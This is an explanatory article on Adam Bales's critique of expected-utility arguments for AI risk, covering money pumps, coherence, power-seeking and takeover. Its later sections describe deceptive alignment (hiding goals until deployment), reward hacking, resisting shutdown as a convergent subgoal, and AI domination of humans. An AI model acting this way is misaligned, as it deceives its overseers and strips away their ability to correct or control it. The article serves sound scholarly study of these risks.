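# Adam Bales on how strong expected-utility arguments for AI risk are

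## The argument from expected utility to dangerous AI

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Since about 2008, some researchers have used it to predict how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would behave. They argue that a capable enough system would act as if it maximised expected utility, and would therefore have goals. It would gather power to reach those goals, and humans might then lose control of their future.

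The philosopher Adam Bales examined this reasoning step by step while working at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Reuben College lists Bales as the institute's assistant director for philosophy and a senior research fellow there. An apparently newer entry in PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists Bales at Google DeepMind.

Four of Bales's works bear on the argument. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which he wrote alone, appeared in *Philosophical Studies* on 5 August 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of the wider debate, followed in January 2024, with William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini as equal co-authors. Bales was the sole author of *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), which appeared as a working paper in April 2024 and in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2025. The fourth work, "Deceit and Power",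 is a chapter he wrote with the AI researcher Richard Ngo for *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025).

### Expected utility

A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, which is the sum of the payoffs weighted by their chances: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. Bales starts from this example and makes two changes to reach the general theory. The first replaces money with utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, because agents care about more than money. The second replaces objective chances with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, because agents seldom know the chances.

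Let S be the set of possible states of the world. Write Cr(s) for the agent's credence in state s, and U(sₐ) for the utility of what happens if the agent performs act a in that state. The expected utility (EU) of the act is then:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ), summed over every state s in S.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, with credence 0.8 that it will rain and 0.2 that it will stay dry. They assign a utility of 10 to staying dry without the umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 6 to carrying the umbrella in any weather. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Taking it has an expected utility of 6, so an EU maximiser takes it.

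A prediction that AI will maximise expected utility could mean that the system stores a utility function and calculates expected utilities, or only that it chooses as if it did. Bales uses the weaker "as if" reading, since the system's internal workings make no difference for predicting its behaviour.

### The four axioms

Even an agent that doesn't explicitly represent utilities has preferences, and the theory can start from those. Bales reads preferences behaviourally, as dispositions to choose one thing over another. The agent chooses between prospects, which are probability distributions over possible outcomes, such as a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1−p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and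 C otherwise.

Four axioms constrain these preferences:

- **Completeness.** For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two prospects, even if the comparison ends in indifference.
- **Transitivity.** For all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preference has the same structure as height: if Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Alice is taller than Carol.
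- **Continuity.** For all A, B and C, if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, each strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. The agent will give up a middling prospect for a gamble between the best and the worst if the odds are good enough, and will refuse the gamble if they are bad enough.
- **Independence.** For all A and B and every p strictly between 0 and 1, if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 30% chance of tea, with water otherwise, to a 30% chance of coffee, with water otherwise.

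Each of these can be disputed as a description of real agents. Completeness fails for anyone who cannot rank two goods but is not indifferent between them. Long before writing about AI, Bales co-wrote a 2014 paper, listed on PhilPeople, called "Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences", which argues for revising the orthodox theory so that it can advise such people.

A representation theorem connects the axioms to the formula. In the version Bales takes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, any agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. This means there is a way to assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent prefers prospect A to prospect B exactly when A has the higher expected utility. The utilities only summarise the agent's preferences. Doubling every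 utility, or adding a million to each, would still describe the same preferences.

The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and it does not establish that any machine's will. Using it to make a forecast about AI therefore requires a reason to expect that capable systems will have such preferences. Bales also assumes that AI systems have credences, and flags this as a substantial assumption.

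### The money pump

The usual reason is that agents who violate the axioms can be led into a certain loss. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and £1.00. It pays a trader a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again, but only 97p. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after 33 laps the agent has an apple and one penny.

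This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but end in a guaranteed loss. An agent is exploitable if its preferences leave it open to a money pump. The fruit trader's victim prefers a banana to an apple and a carrot to a banana, so transitivity requires it to like a carrot at least as much as an apple. It violates transitivity because it prefers the apple. No assignment of utilities fits these preferences either, because the apple would need a higher utility than itself.

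The example does not depend on money. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tells a similar story about pizza toppings in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, and points out that the penny can stand for wasted time. He credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with a version about cities, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose spends a lot of time taking taxis from one to the next.

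Cycles are the simplest case, and Yudkowsky extends the idea to rates of exchange. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. As long as she values apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, whatever oranges are worth to her. Yudkowsky calls a strategy dominated when some available alternative is better in this way. To avoid dominated strategies, Alice has to trade at rates that fit some consistent set of relative values.

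Another of Yudkowsky's cases shows how an agent can end up with "as if" utilities that it never thinks about. Robert, a hospital administrator, cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save two more lives and spend $900,000 less by reversing the two decisions. Once no such improvement remains, Robert chooses as if he put a consistent dollar price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. He need not have any such price in mind, and may find the idea of one repugnant.

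However, an observer can't infer what Robert ought to value from the fact that his price is consistent. He could count a child's life as worth five grandparents' lives and still avoid every dominated strategy. Coherence constrains only how an agent's preferences fit together, so the argument needs further steps to reach an alarming conclusion.

### From coherence to loss of control

The full argument, from decision theory to catastrophe, runs as follows:

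1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid exploitation.
2. Because they avoid exploitation, they will act as if they maximise expected utility.
3. Because they act in this way, they will have goals.
4. Because they have goals, they will seek power.
5. If they gain enough of it, humans may lose control.

The case for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that developers will put enormous effort into building systems that are good at getting things done, and an agent that anyone can drain of its resources is bad at this. Together with the money pumps and the representation theorem, this seems to imply EU maximisation. Arguments that infer from the threat of exploitation that capable agents will come to act like EU maximisers are called coherence arguments.

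A goal-directed system chooses its actions because they promote some goal. Bales and colleagues note that EU maximisers "can be viewed as certain sorts of goal-driven agents", with the utility function serving as the goal. But not every goal-directed system is an EU maximiser, because a system can pursue a goal doggedly while its choices violate one of the axioms.

The argument relies on the thesis of instrumental convergence to explain why an AI would seek power. According to this thesis, certain subgoals are useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals. The standard list includes self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. Bales and colleagues illustrate the thesis with an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or rent computers to search for proofs. It would also have a reason to avoid being shut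 down, since it could then prove no more theorems. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to do nothing, which would have little use for money.

Bales follows other writers in using "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Power is then useful almost by definition. The open questions are whether AI systems will have goals that power serves, and how much power they would want before they had enough. A system has a reason to keep seeking power if its goal is what Bales calls broadly-scoped, meaning that it covers long periods and large scales and is not easily satisfied.

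The last step is that such AI systems, in pursuing resources and influence, might come into conflict with people who want the same things, or might disempower people to stop them from interfering. Bales reserves the term "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. The term excludes cases in which a small group of people uses AI to rule everyone else, or in which the world slowly becomes too complicated for people to steer.

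### Where the argument came from

More than one author developed the argument. Bales traces the coherence argument to Omohundro, who hinted at it in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives". Early versions relied on self-modification. On these versions, an AI can rewrite itself more easily than a human can because it is made of code, and it would have a motive to repair its preferences if it noticed that it was vulnerable to money pumps. Bales doubts that AI systems would necessarily do this, so he rebuilds the argument around the processes that make them capable, including human engineering and competition between systems.

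Omohundro's 2008 paper is also a source for instrumental convergence, as is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". Bostrom paired the idea with the orthogonality thesis, according to which an arbitrarily intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. This matters for the last step of the argument because, if great intelligence brought humane values with it, a powerful AI might be no threat, however many resources it gathered.

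Yudkowsky developed the coherence argument in a 2015 article titled "Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent", in which the word "appear" is already a qualification. The essay with the pizzas and the hospital, which Bales dates to 2019, makes the qualification explicit. Yudkowsky concedes there that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, because no agent can consider every possibility. A powerful AI might therefore go in circles in ways too subtle for humans to notice. If humans cannot catch it in a mistake, it may still make sense for them to treat it as having coherent preferences.

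That claim is about how an AI looks to less capable observers, and it is much weaker than the claim that the AI satisfies four axioms in every choice it could face. Bales acknowledges this difference and says Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the simple argument suggests.

### Which steps Bales examines

Bales gives the coherence argument a precise form, the EU argument, in the 2023 paper on exploitation. Its three premises are that an exploitability argument supports each of the four axioms, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AI acts as an EU maximiser helps to predict what it will do. The first two premises are meant to show that advanced AI will act as an EU maximiser. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, which Bales takes to mean systems at least roughly comparable to humans across creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks.

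The two joint works are mainly about goals and power. Bales and colleagues review the case for instrumental convergence and for orthogonality, and treat coherence arguments as only one reason to expect AI systems to have goals. Bales's chapter with Ngo approaches misalignment through machine learning, and Bales cites it for the link between broadly-scoped goals and the pursuit of resources and survival.

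In the takeover paper, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. Bales observes that writers on takeover had concentrated on showing that AI might seize power, and had paid much less attention to whether humans would be disempowered as a result.

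## Why Bales rejects the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Bales calls the three premises of the EU argument Exploitability (for every axiom, there is a money pump that exploits agents who violate it), Avoidance (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will not be exploitable) and Informativeness (the conclusion helps to predict what AGI will do). He rejects all three, though he thinks a weaker version of each may be true.

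### Exploitability: no money pump for continuity

Bales accepts that money pumps exist for transitivity and independence, and suspects one works for completeness. He finds none for continuity, the axiom that an agent will risk a bad outcome if the odds are good enough.

Suppose an agent ranks £10 above £5 and £5 above death, but prefers a certain £5 to any gamble between £10 and death, however small the chance of death. This violates continuity. If the agent also ranks £9.99 between £10 and £5, then by transitivity it prefers £9.99 to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to swap a ticket with a 90% chance of £10 and a 10% chance of death for a certain £10. It will pay the same penny when the risk of death is 1%, 0.1% or one in a trillion.

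Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The fruit trader's victim ends up with the same apple and less money whatever happens, but the agent with the ticket gets something for its penny, because it might have died if it had kept the ticket. The price looks odd when the risk is tiny, but the agent has not accepted a guaranteed loss. Bales takes this argument from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), who tries to defend every axiom of the theory with money pumps, including continuity, in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*. The two therefore disagree about whether the continuity case counts as a money pump. This matters for forecasts about AI because capable systems were expected to avoid exploitation on the grounds that sure losses drain their resources.

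Bales doubts one claim that a defender of the EU argument could make, that AGI will avoid quasi-exploitation too. An AGI designed to promote wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then accept a fixed loss to remove any chance of this, however small. A swindler couldn't easily profit from the AGI by promising infinite value in return for £100, because the AGI would have to consider that the swindler might be lying and that it might have better uses for the money.

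Another option is to drop continuity. Some formal models of choice do without it, and Bales points to one that also does without completeness. But these models rule out less behaviour, so they may be little help in predicting what an AGI will do. A theorist could also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and use money pumps to support only the other axioms. Bales takes this approach seriously, as long as users of the model remember that continuity is an assumption.

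### The dispute with Thornley over completeness

These repairs work best if money pumps support the other three axioms. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that they support the completeness axiom.

Thornley starts from the fact that an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, an extra dollar in either pot will settle the choice. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out. An agent can have a preferential gap even if it has to pick something, because it can pick arbitrarily and still be unmoved by the extra dollar.

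The money pump against such an agent starts with the agent holding the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. The trader then offers just the egg for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has the egg back but has lost the dollar.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow these trades but don't require them. The agent could follow a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It would keep the album, because it earlier gave up the egg with the dollar. Thornley proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The policy also protects it from every money pump for completeness.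 A trader can't use the agent's lack of preference to push it round a cycle, because the policy makes it refuse the last trade.

If this is right, it also undermines the case for the other axioms, since Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, as Thornley points out. And an agent with incomplete preferences can't be an EU maximiser even if it satisfies every other axiom.

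Bales responds in a footnote that Thornley asks whether AGI will actually decide by maximising expected utility, whereas he asks only how to model its behaviour. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose, but he says he can't do the issue justice there and gives no argument. It is hard to see why the difference in purpose would rescue the money pump, since an agent with a preferential gap also behaves differently from an indifferent one, in that the extra dollar doesn't change its choices. If the money pump fails, Bales thinks that some combination of his repairs could still work, with modifications.

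### Avoidance: costs and benefits of being unexploitable

Even if violating any axiom exposed an agent to a money pump, AGI would satisfy all the axioms only if it avoided every such pump. The reason to expect AGI to avoid them is the effort that goes into making systems capable, which Bales calls optimisation power. He expects some of this to come from AI itself, as well as from engineers and competition.

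Bales first replies that some institutions face fierce competition and are still exploitable. A company board might have three members choosing among three options. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is transitive, but when the board votes, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The board's preferences are therefore cyclic, like those of the fruit trader's victim. Many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because the exploitability does little harm in practice or because the benefits of voting outweigh it. Democracies can also have cyclic preferences, as one government replaces another.

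Bales also argues that immunity to money pumps is less useful than it seems. A money pump does no harm if nobody uses it, and to use it an adversary must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the means. If the flaw concerns a rare mineral, for example, the adversary needs some of that mineral. An adversary who can't use a money pump can still lie to the agent as fraudsters do, profit from knowing more about the market as investors do, or make threats as states do. These methods work even against agents whose preferences are perfectly coherent. Bales grants that immunity still has some benefit. An agent with flawed preferences could lose out through an unlucky run of events even without an adversary, and an AI that can read another AI's source code might find money pumps that no human would.

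Bales weighs these modest benefits against several drawbacks. Effort that developers put into making a system's preferences coherent can't go into something that might protect it better, such as teaching it about financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent represents the world in fine detail, even for an agent that only acts as if it maximised, since it would somehow have to solve the same problem. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, because an agent could use a coarser picture of the world or approximate the ideal. But a coarser picture loses information, and a close approximation still takes computing power.

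Another problem arises when an AGI designs its own successor. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it must remove or reverse one of these preferences. Suppose it reverses the last, so the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then give up resources to get A instead of C. The original AGI would consider this worse than wasting the resources, because it prefers C. So an AGI with circular preferences may have a reason not to build a coherent successor, at least if it cares about the outcomes themselves and not about who brings them about.

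Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. He thinks it may still be true that optimisation will push AGI towards approximating an unexploitable agent, mostly in situations it is likely to meet and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. He does not say how close the approximation will be.

Some defenders of coherence arguments already held a similar view. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes coherence as a pressure that makes some behaviour more likely. An agent or its makers may have a reason to fix its conflicting preferences, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace also expects the pressure to favour goal-directed behaviour, since an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it wastes effort. But Grace doesn't claim to know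 how strong the pressure is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds "non-zero pressure" towards coherence but no guarantee of it.

Bales can accept all of this. He also allows for Yudkowsky's weaker claim that a powerful AI would look like an EU maximiser to humans. An AGI that was immune only to exploitation by humans would get much of the benefit of full immunity while giving up less, and it might then act as an EU maximiser in most of its dealings with people.

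### Tests on language models

Bales also suggests that greater intelligence might make agents less coherent. Psychologists have observed that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, so its preferences can conflict in more ways. Bales cites a 2023 blog post by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who called this the hot mess theory. Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous humans, institutions and machine-learning models. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey recorded the impressions of very few people, and Bales treats the general idea as only suggestive.

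Mazeika, Yin and colleagues have since tested language models directly. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in many pairs. They looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The rate fell steeply as models grew more capable, to below 1% in the largest models.

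The same team estimated a utility for each outcome and checked whether a model valued a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, at the average utility of its possible results. More capable models came closer to this average. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

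These results count against the idea that more capable systems always have messier preferences, and they fit the view that AI is moving towards EU maximisation. But Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the two options and pooled the answers, so a model that always chose the first option would appear to have no preference, even though its answers depended on the order, which is irrelevant. They measured completeness by how decisively a model chose, not by Thornley's test of whether slightly improving one option creates a preference for it. In the open questions, even the largest models often did not choose the option they supposedly valued most.

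In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues measured whether models fail in the same way each time. A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, and partly variance if its answers differ. They defined error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is. They collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, covering science, coding and safety.

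Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning in every setting. Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones but clearly more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

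Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers to the same question cut the variance, but the researchers point out that an AI acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

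The two studies are compatible, since a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes on average and still act erratically in a long task. Scattered errors don't violate the axioms either, because a wrong answer to a physics question isn't a preference. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had well-specified targets, and they note that if developers train a system on the wrong objective, consistent error could come to dominate as the system improves. For Bales's purposes, the experiments support the view that present models approximate EU maximisation unevenly, though neither team tried to run a money pump on a model with something to lose.

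### Informativeness: any behaviour fits some utility function

Suppose that AGI did act exactly as an EU maximiser. Bales argues that this alone would tell us nothing about what it will do.

The fruit trader's victim, who pays for three swaps and ends up with an apple again, may want a banana at the time of the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If the right fruit at each moment has a utility of 1, any other fruit 0 and each penny 0.1, the victim gains 3 from the trades and loses 0.3 in pennies, so it did well. An apple now and an apple later are different outcomes on this description, so no preference is circular. Bales notes that an observer can describe any agent as maximising utility by assigning positive utility to exactly the actions it performs and zero to everything else.

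Expected utility (EU) theory can predict an AGI's behaviour only if we limit which utility functions the AGI could have. Mazeika and colleagues in effect did this by fixing their list of outcomes in advance, so that a pet parrot was the same outcome in every comparison and cyclic preferences counted as cyclic. For future systems, Bales suggests studying current techniques, if AGI is likely to descend from them, or arguing that its utility function will be fairly simple because simple functions are easier to compute with. The AGI's beliefs need limits too, since strange enough probabilities can also explain any choice. The weaker claim is then that AGI will approximate an EU maximiser with a particular kind of utility function. Defending this claim takes more than minimal assumptions about AI, so the argument loses its main attraction.

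Grace offers a different answer to the triviality objection, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah had raised earlier. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, so the user ends up paying $6 for evenings only. An observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal. But if the assistant's internal mechanisms in fact lead it to favour better memberships and more money, and to weigh them inconsistently, the assistant or its maker has a reason to change those mechanisms, and its behaviour will change too.

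This is a good reply, but it depends on facts about what goes on inside the system, so it gives up the purely behavioural reading of preferences on which Bales built the expected utility argument. Grace accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences inside it. So Grace and Bales both need substantive knowledge of the AI before they can use the theory to predict anything.

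### Several models instead of one

Once researchers have that knowledge, they might not need expected utility at all. Bales sees some merit in this suggestion, since it may matter less whether an AGI fits an exact formula than whether it is broadly goal-directed and what its goals are. But he would keep the theory and use it alongside informal ideas of goal-directedness, game theory for how AGIs, humans and institutions interact, and perhaps predictive processing, a model of the mind from cognitive science. He calls these "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty" and expects all of them to mislead in places.

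*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) later raised similar problems for describing human preferences with utility functions. It illustrates triviality with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Without limits on the shopper's utility function, nobody can tell a sensible function from one that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Many utility functions are also too hard to maximise, and people have incomplete preferences, so a utility function is at best an approximation even for humans, the agents we know best.

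In an online discussion of Bales's paper, one reader wished that the section on Avoidance had considered the observer's point of view. If you can't exploit an AI, it may be useful to model it as an EU maximiser even though it is a complicated and flawed process. Similarly, a poor chess player may have no better way to predict an above-average opponent than to expect good moves. The reader admitted that the argument is a little circular, because whether an agent has been exploited depends on how one keeps score. In chess, the rules define the score, and the weaker player already knows that the opponent is trying to win. With an AGI, the observer would first have to find out what it was trying to do.

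## Goals, power-seeking and takeover without expected utility theory

A system can be goal-directed without being an EU maximiser. So even though the EU argument fails, AI might have goals for some other reason, seek power to reach them, and take that power away from people. Bales's later work covers each of these steps without relying on expected utility theory.

### Why AI might have goals anyway

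The main alternative to the coherence argument is that goals are useful. Bales and colleagues credit this argument to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system that competently pursues goals will be good at complicated tasks in the real world. Developers might therefore build goal-directed systems on purpose, as they tried to do with Auto-GPT, an assistant that gives ChatGPT internet access and other ways to act. They might also produce one by accident, if they train a system until it does a hard task well and pursuing a goal is a good way to do that task.

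This argument requires the system itself to have goals. Developers could have goals of their own and train the system with rewards without giving it any. A reward is a score that determines how training changes the system, and a system could earn high scores without aiming at anything.

The engineer Eric Drexler objected in a 2019 report that it is both possible and desirable to build advanced AI without goals of this kind. His alternative is "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each do a particular kind of job. Bales and his co-authors report the objection without settling it. Its strength depends on how well such systems would compete with goal-directed ones. The case for concern requires only that some AI systems have goals, so it still holds if people build goal-directed systems they could have done without. Somebody will probably build goal-directed systems if they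 are much more useful than the alternative.

A referee put a more radical objection to Bales, based on the work of the philosopher John Haugeland. The objection is that a system must "give a damn" to have goals, and that this requires a body and a place in a social world, neither of which AI can have. Bales thinks this should shift our views a little but doubts that it is decisive. Engineers might one day build systems that do give a damn, and a system may be able to pursue goals dangerously without caring about anything in Haugeland's sense.

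### Typical goals and actual goals

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why any AI systems that do have goals would seek power. Bales and colleagues point out that some subgoals on the standard list may be widely useful when others aren't. Peter Salib, for example, argues that an AI may not want to improve itself, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow assessed several of the proposed subgoals and found some plausibly convergent and others not.

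More importantly, safety depends on the goals AI systems will actually have, a point the survey credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Human intentions, technical limits and training data will all constrain these goals, so they may be quite unlike a typical possible goal. Power could therefore help with most possible goals but be of little use for the ones AI systems end up with.

This observation also weakens some sceptical arguments. Bales and his co-authors criticise Gallow's negative results for assuming that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. They want both sides to say more about which goals AI will probably have. Anyone who thinks those goals could be almost arbitrary should explain why.

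The orthogonality thesis, that great intelligence can go with almost any final goal, faces a similar difficulty. It could be true and still not matter if the goals that AI systems actually develop do not combine with great intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the thesis more directly. They accept that a system could be very good at finding the means to any end, but argue that AI would threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its ends. They think such a system would seek ethical coherence, and so might give up a terrible goal. Bales and his co-authors reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals go together in humans, they might in AI as well.

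### How training could produce broad goals and deception

How much power an AI would want depends on the scope of its goal. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. If its goal is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, the system needs very little power. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how, no amount of power is enough. The second goal is broadly scoped, and most of the alarming predictions about AI depend on AI having goals like it.

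Bales's chapter with Ngo, "Deceit and Power", is about how machine learning could lead to misaligned goals, which Ngo and Bales define as goals that are "undesirable from a human perspective". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses the chapter as one version of a common argument from misalignment. Ngo and Bales also state instrumental convergence more strongly than the survey does. They attribute to Bostrom the claim that survival, resources and new technology are useful for "almost any final goal", not just for a wide variety of goals.

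Misalignment can arise because of how reinforcement learning works. A system attempts a task, receives a reward that depends on how it did, and is then modified so that it will do better by that measure. The developers choose the reward, but they don't directly choose what the system will aim at. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which this can go wrong:

- **Reward misspecification** means that developers accidentally reward behaviour they don't want. In one boat-racing game, they rewarded a system for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points for ever instead of winning the race.
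- **Goal misgeneralisation** means that a system learns something that works in training but leads it astray elsewhere. Researchers trained one system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and it went on collecting them in places where there were no monsters.

Misgeneralisation, which Ngo and Bales also discuss, could affect the scope of a goal. Suppose developers reward a trading system for each day's profit. A system whose goal is to make money today and one whose goal is to make as much money as possible for ever might trade the same way during training. If so, they would earn the same rewards and only behave differently later. But this doesn't make the broader goal more likely than the narrower one. Bales regards it as an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop broadly-scoped goals.

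The same process could also produce deception. When people judge a system's work, it may earn more reward by misleading them than by doing the job well, and training then reinforces the deceit. A system may also deceive its developers because it already has a goal they would reject. If it understands that they would retrain it or refuse to release it, it may serve its goal best by behaving well until they deploy it, which is called deceptive alignment. Ngo and Bales also stress that advanced systems are hard to interpret, so developers may be unable to find the goal by examining the system's internal workings.

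Thorstad replies that some misalignment is almost certain and usually harmless. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument requires misalignment so severe that a system would accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goal. Thorstad doubts that misgeneralisation is ever that severe, because the best examples come from very simple systems. One of them learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests, whereas any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

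This is a fair criticism of the examples, and it shows that a capable system need not misunderstand its task as a simple one does. It is less convincing about deception, because a system hiding its goals would give the same sensible explanation.

### Power to act and power over people

AI systems that sought power might well get it if they became more capable than humans in many areas and outnumbered us, and if we had already put them in charge of parts of the economy and the military. Bales grants this for the sake of argument in the takeover paper.

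According to Bales, the claim that humans must lose power if AI gains it rests on an equivocation between two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, while power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power-to without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and so able to do more, while the patients can also do more because they are healthy.

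Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, and it doesn't imply that anyone else will lose out. Connecting AI's power to human disempowerment requires a further argument, and Bales distinguishes three things this argument might try to establish.

The first is domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. A good basketball coach has power over how the players train and who plays where, but that power is legitimate because the players consent to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. On some views, domination requires only the ability to control people, even if no one uses it. Bales thinks that AI systems with enough power would probably dominate us in this sense, so he focuses on whether they would use their control.

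The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses influence over civilisation's direction. A human dictatorship would not count, because a human would still be making the decisions.

People could be disenfranchised and still live well. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. We would control our own small part of the galaxy and have no say in the rest. He leaves somewhat open whether this should count as disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad such a future would be.

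### Control, force and trade

AI systems might seek power over people to use our labour, or to stop us from shutting them down or building rivals. Bales thinks it would plausibly be domination if they took control for their own ends. It might not be so bad in other respects. An AI could get people to work for it by paying them, and it could protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies from them, much as governments do now.

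The outlook is worse for AIs with broadly-scoped goals. An AI that wanted to achieve as much as possible might extract as much work from people as it could, and treat even minor interference as a threat. It would also have a reason to direct all of civilisation towards its goal. A system with a narrow goal would usually have no such reason, though Bales mentions exceptions. If taking control were easy enough, many systems with narrow goals might agree to take it together. The separate actions of such systems might also combine to cause a disaster none of them intended.

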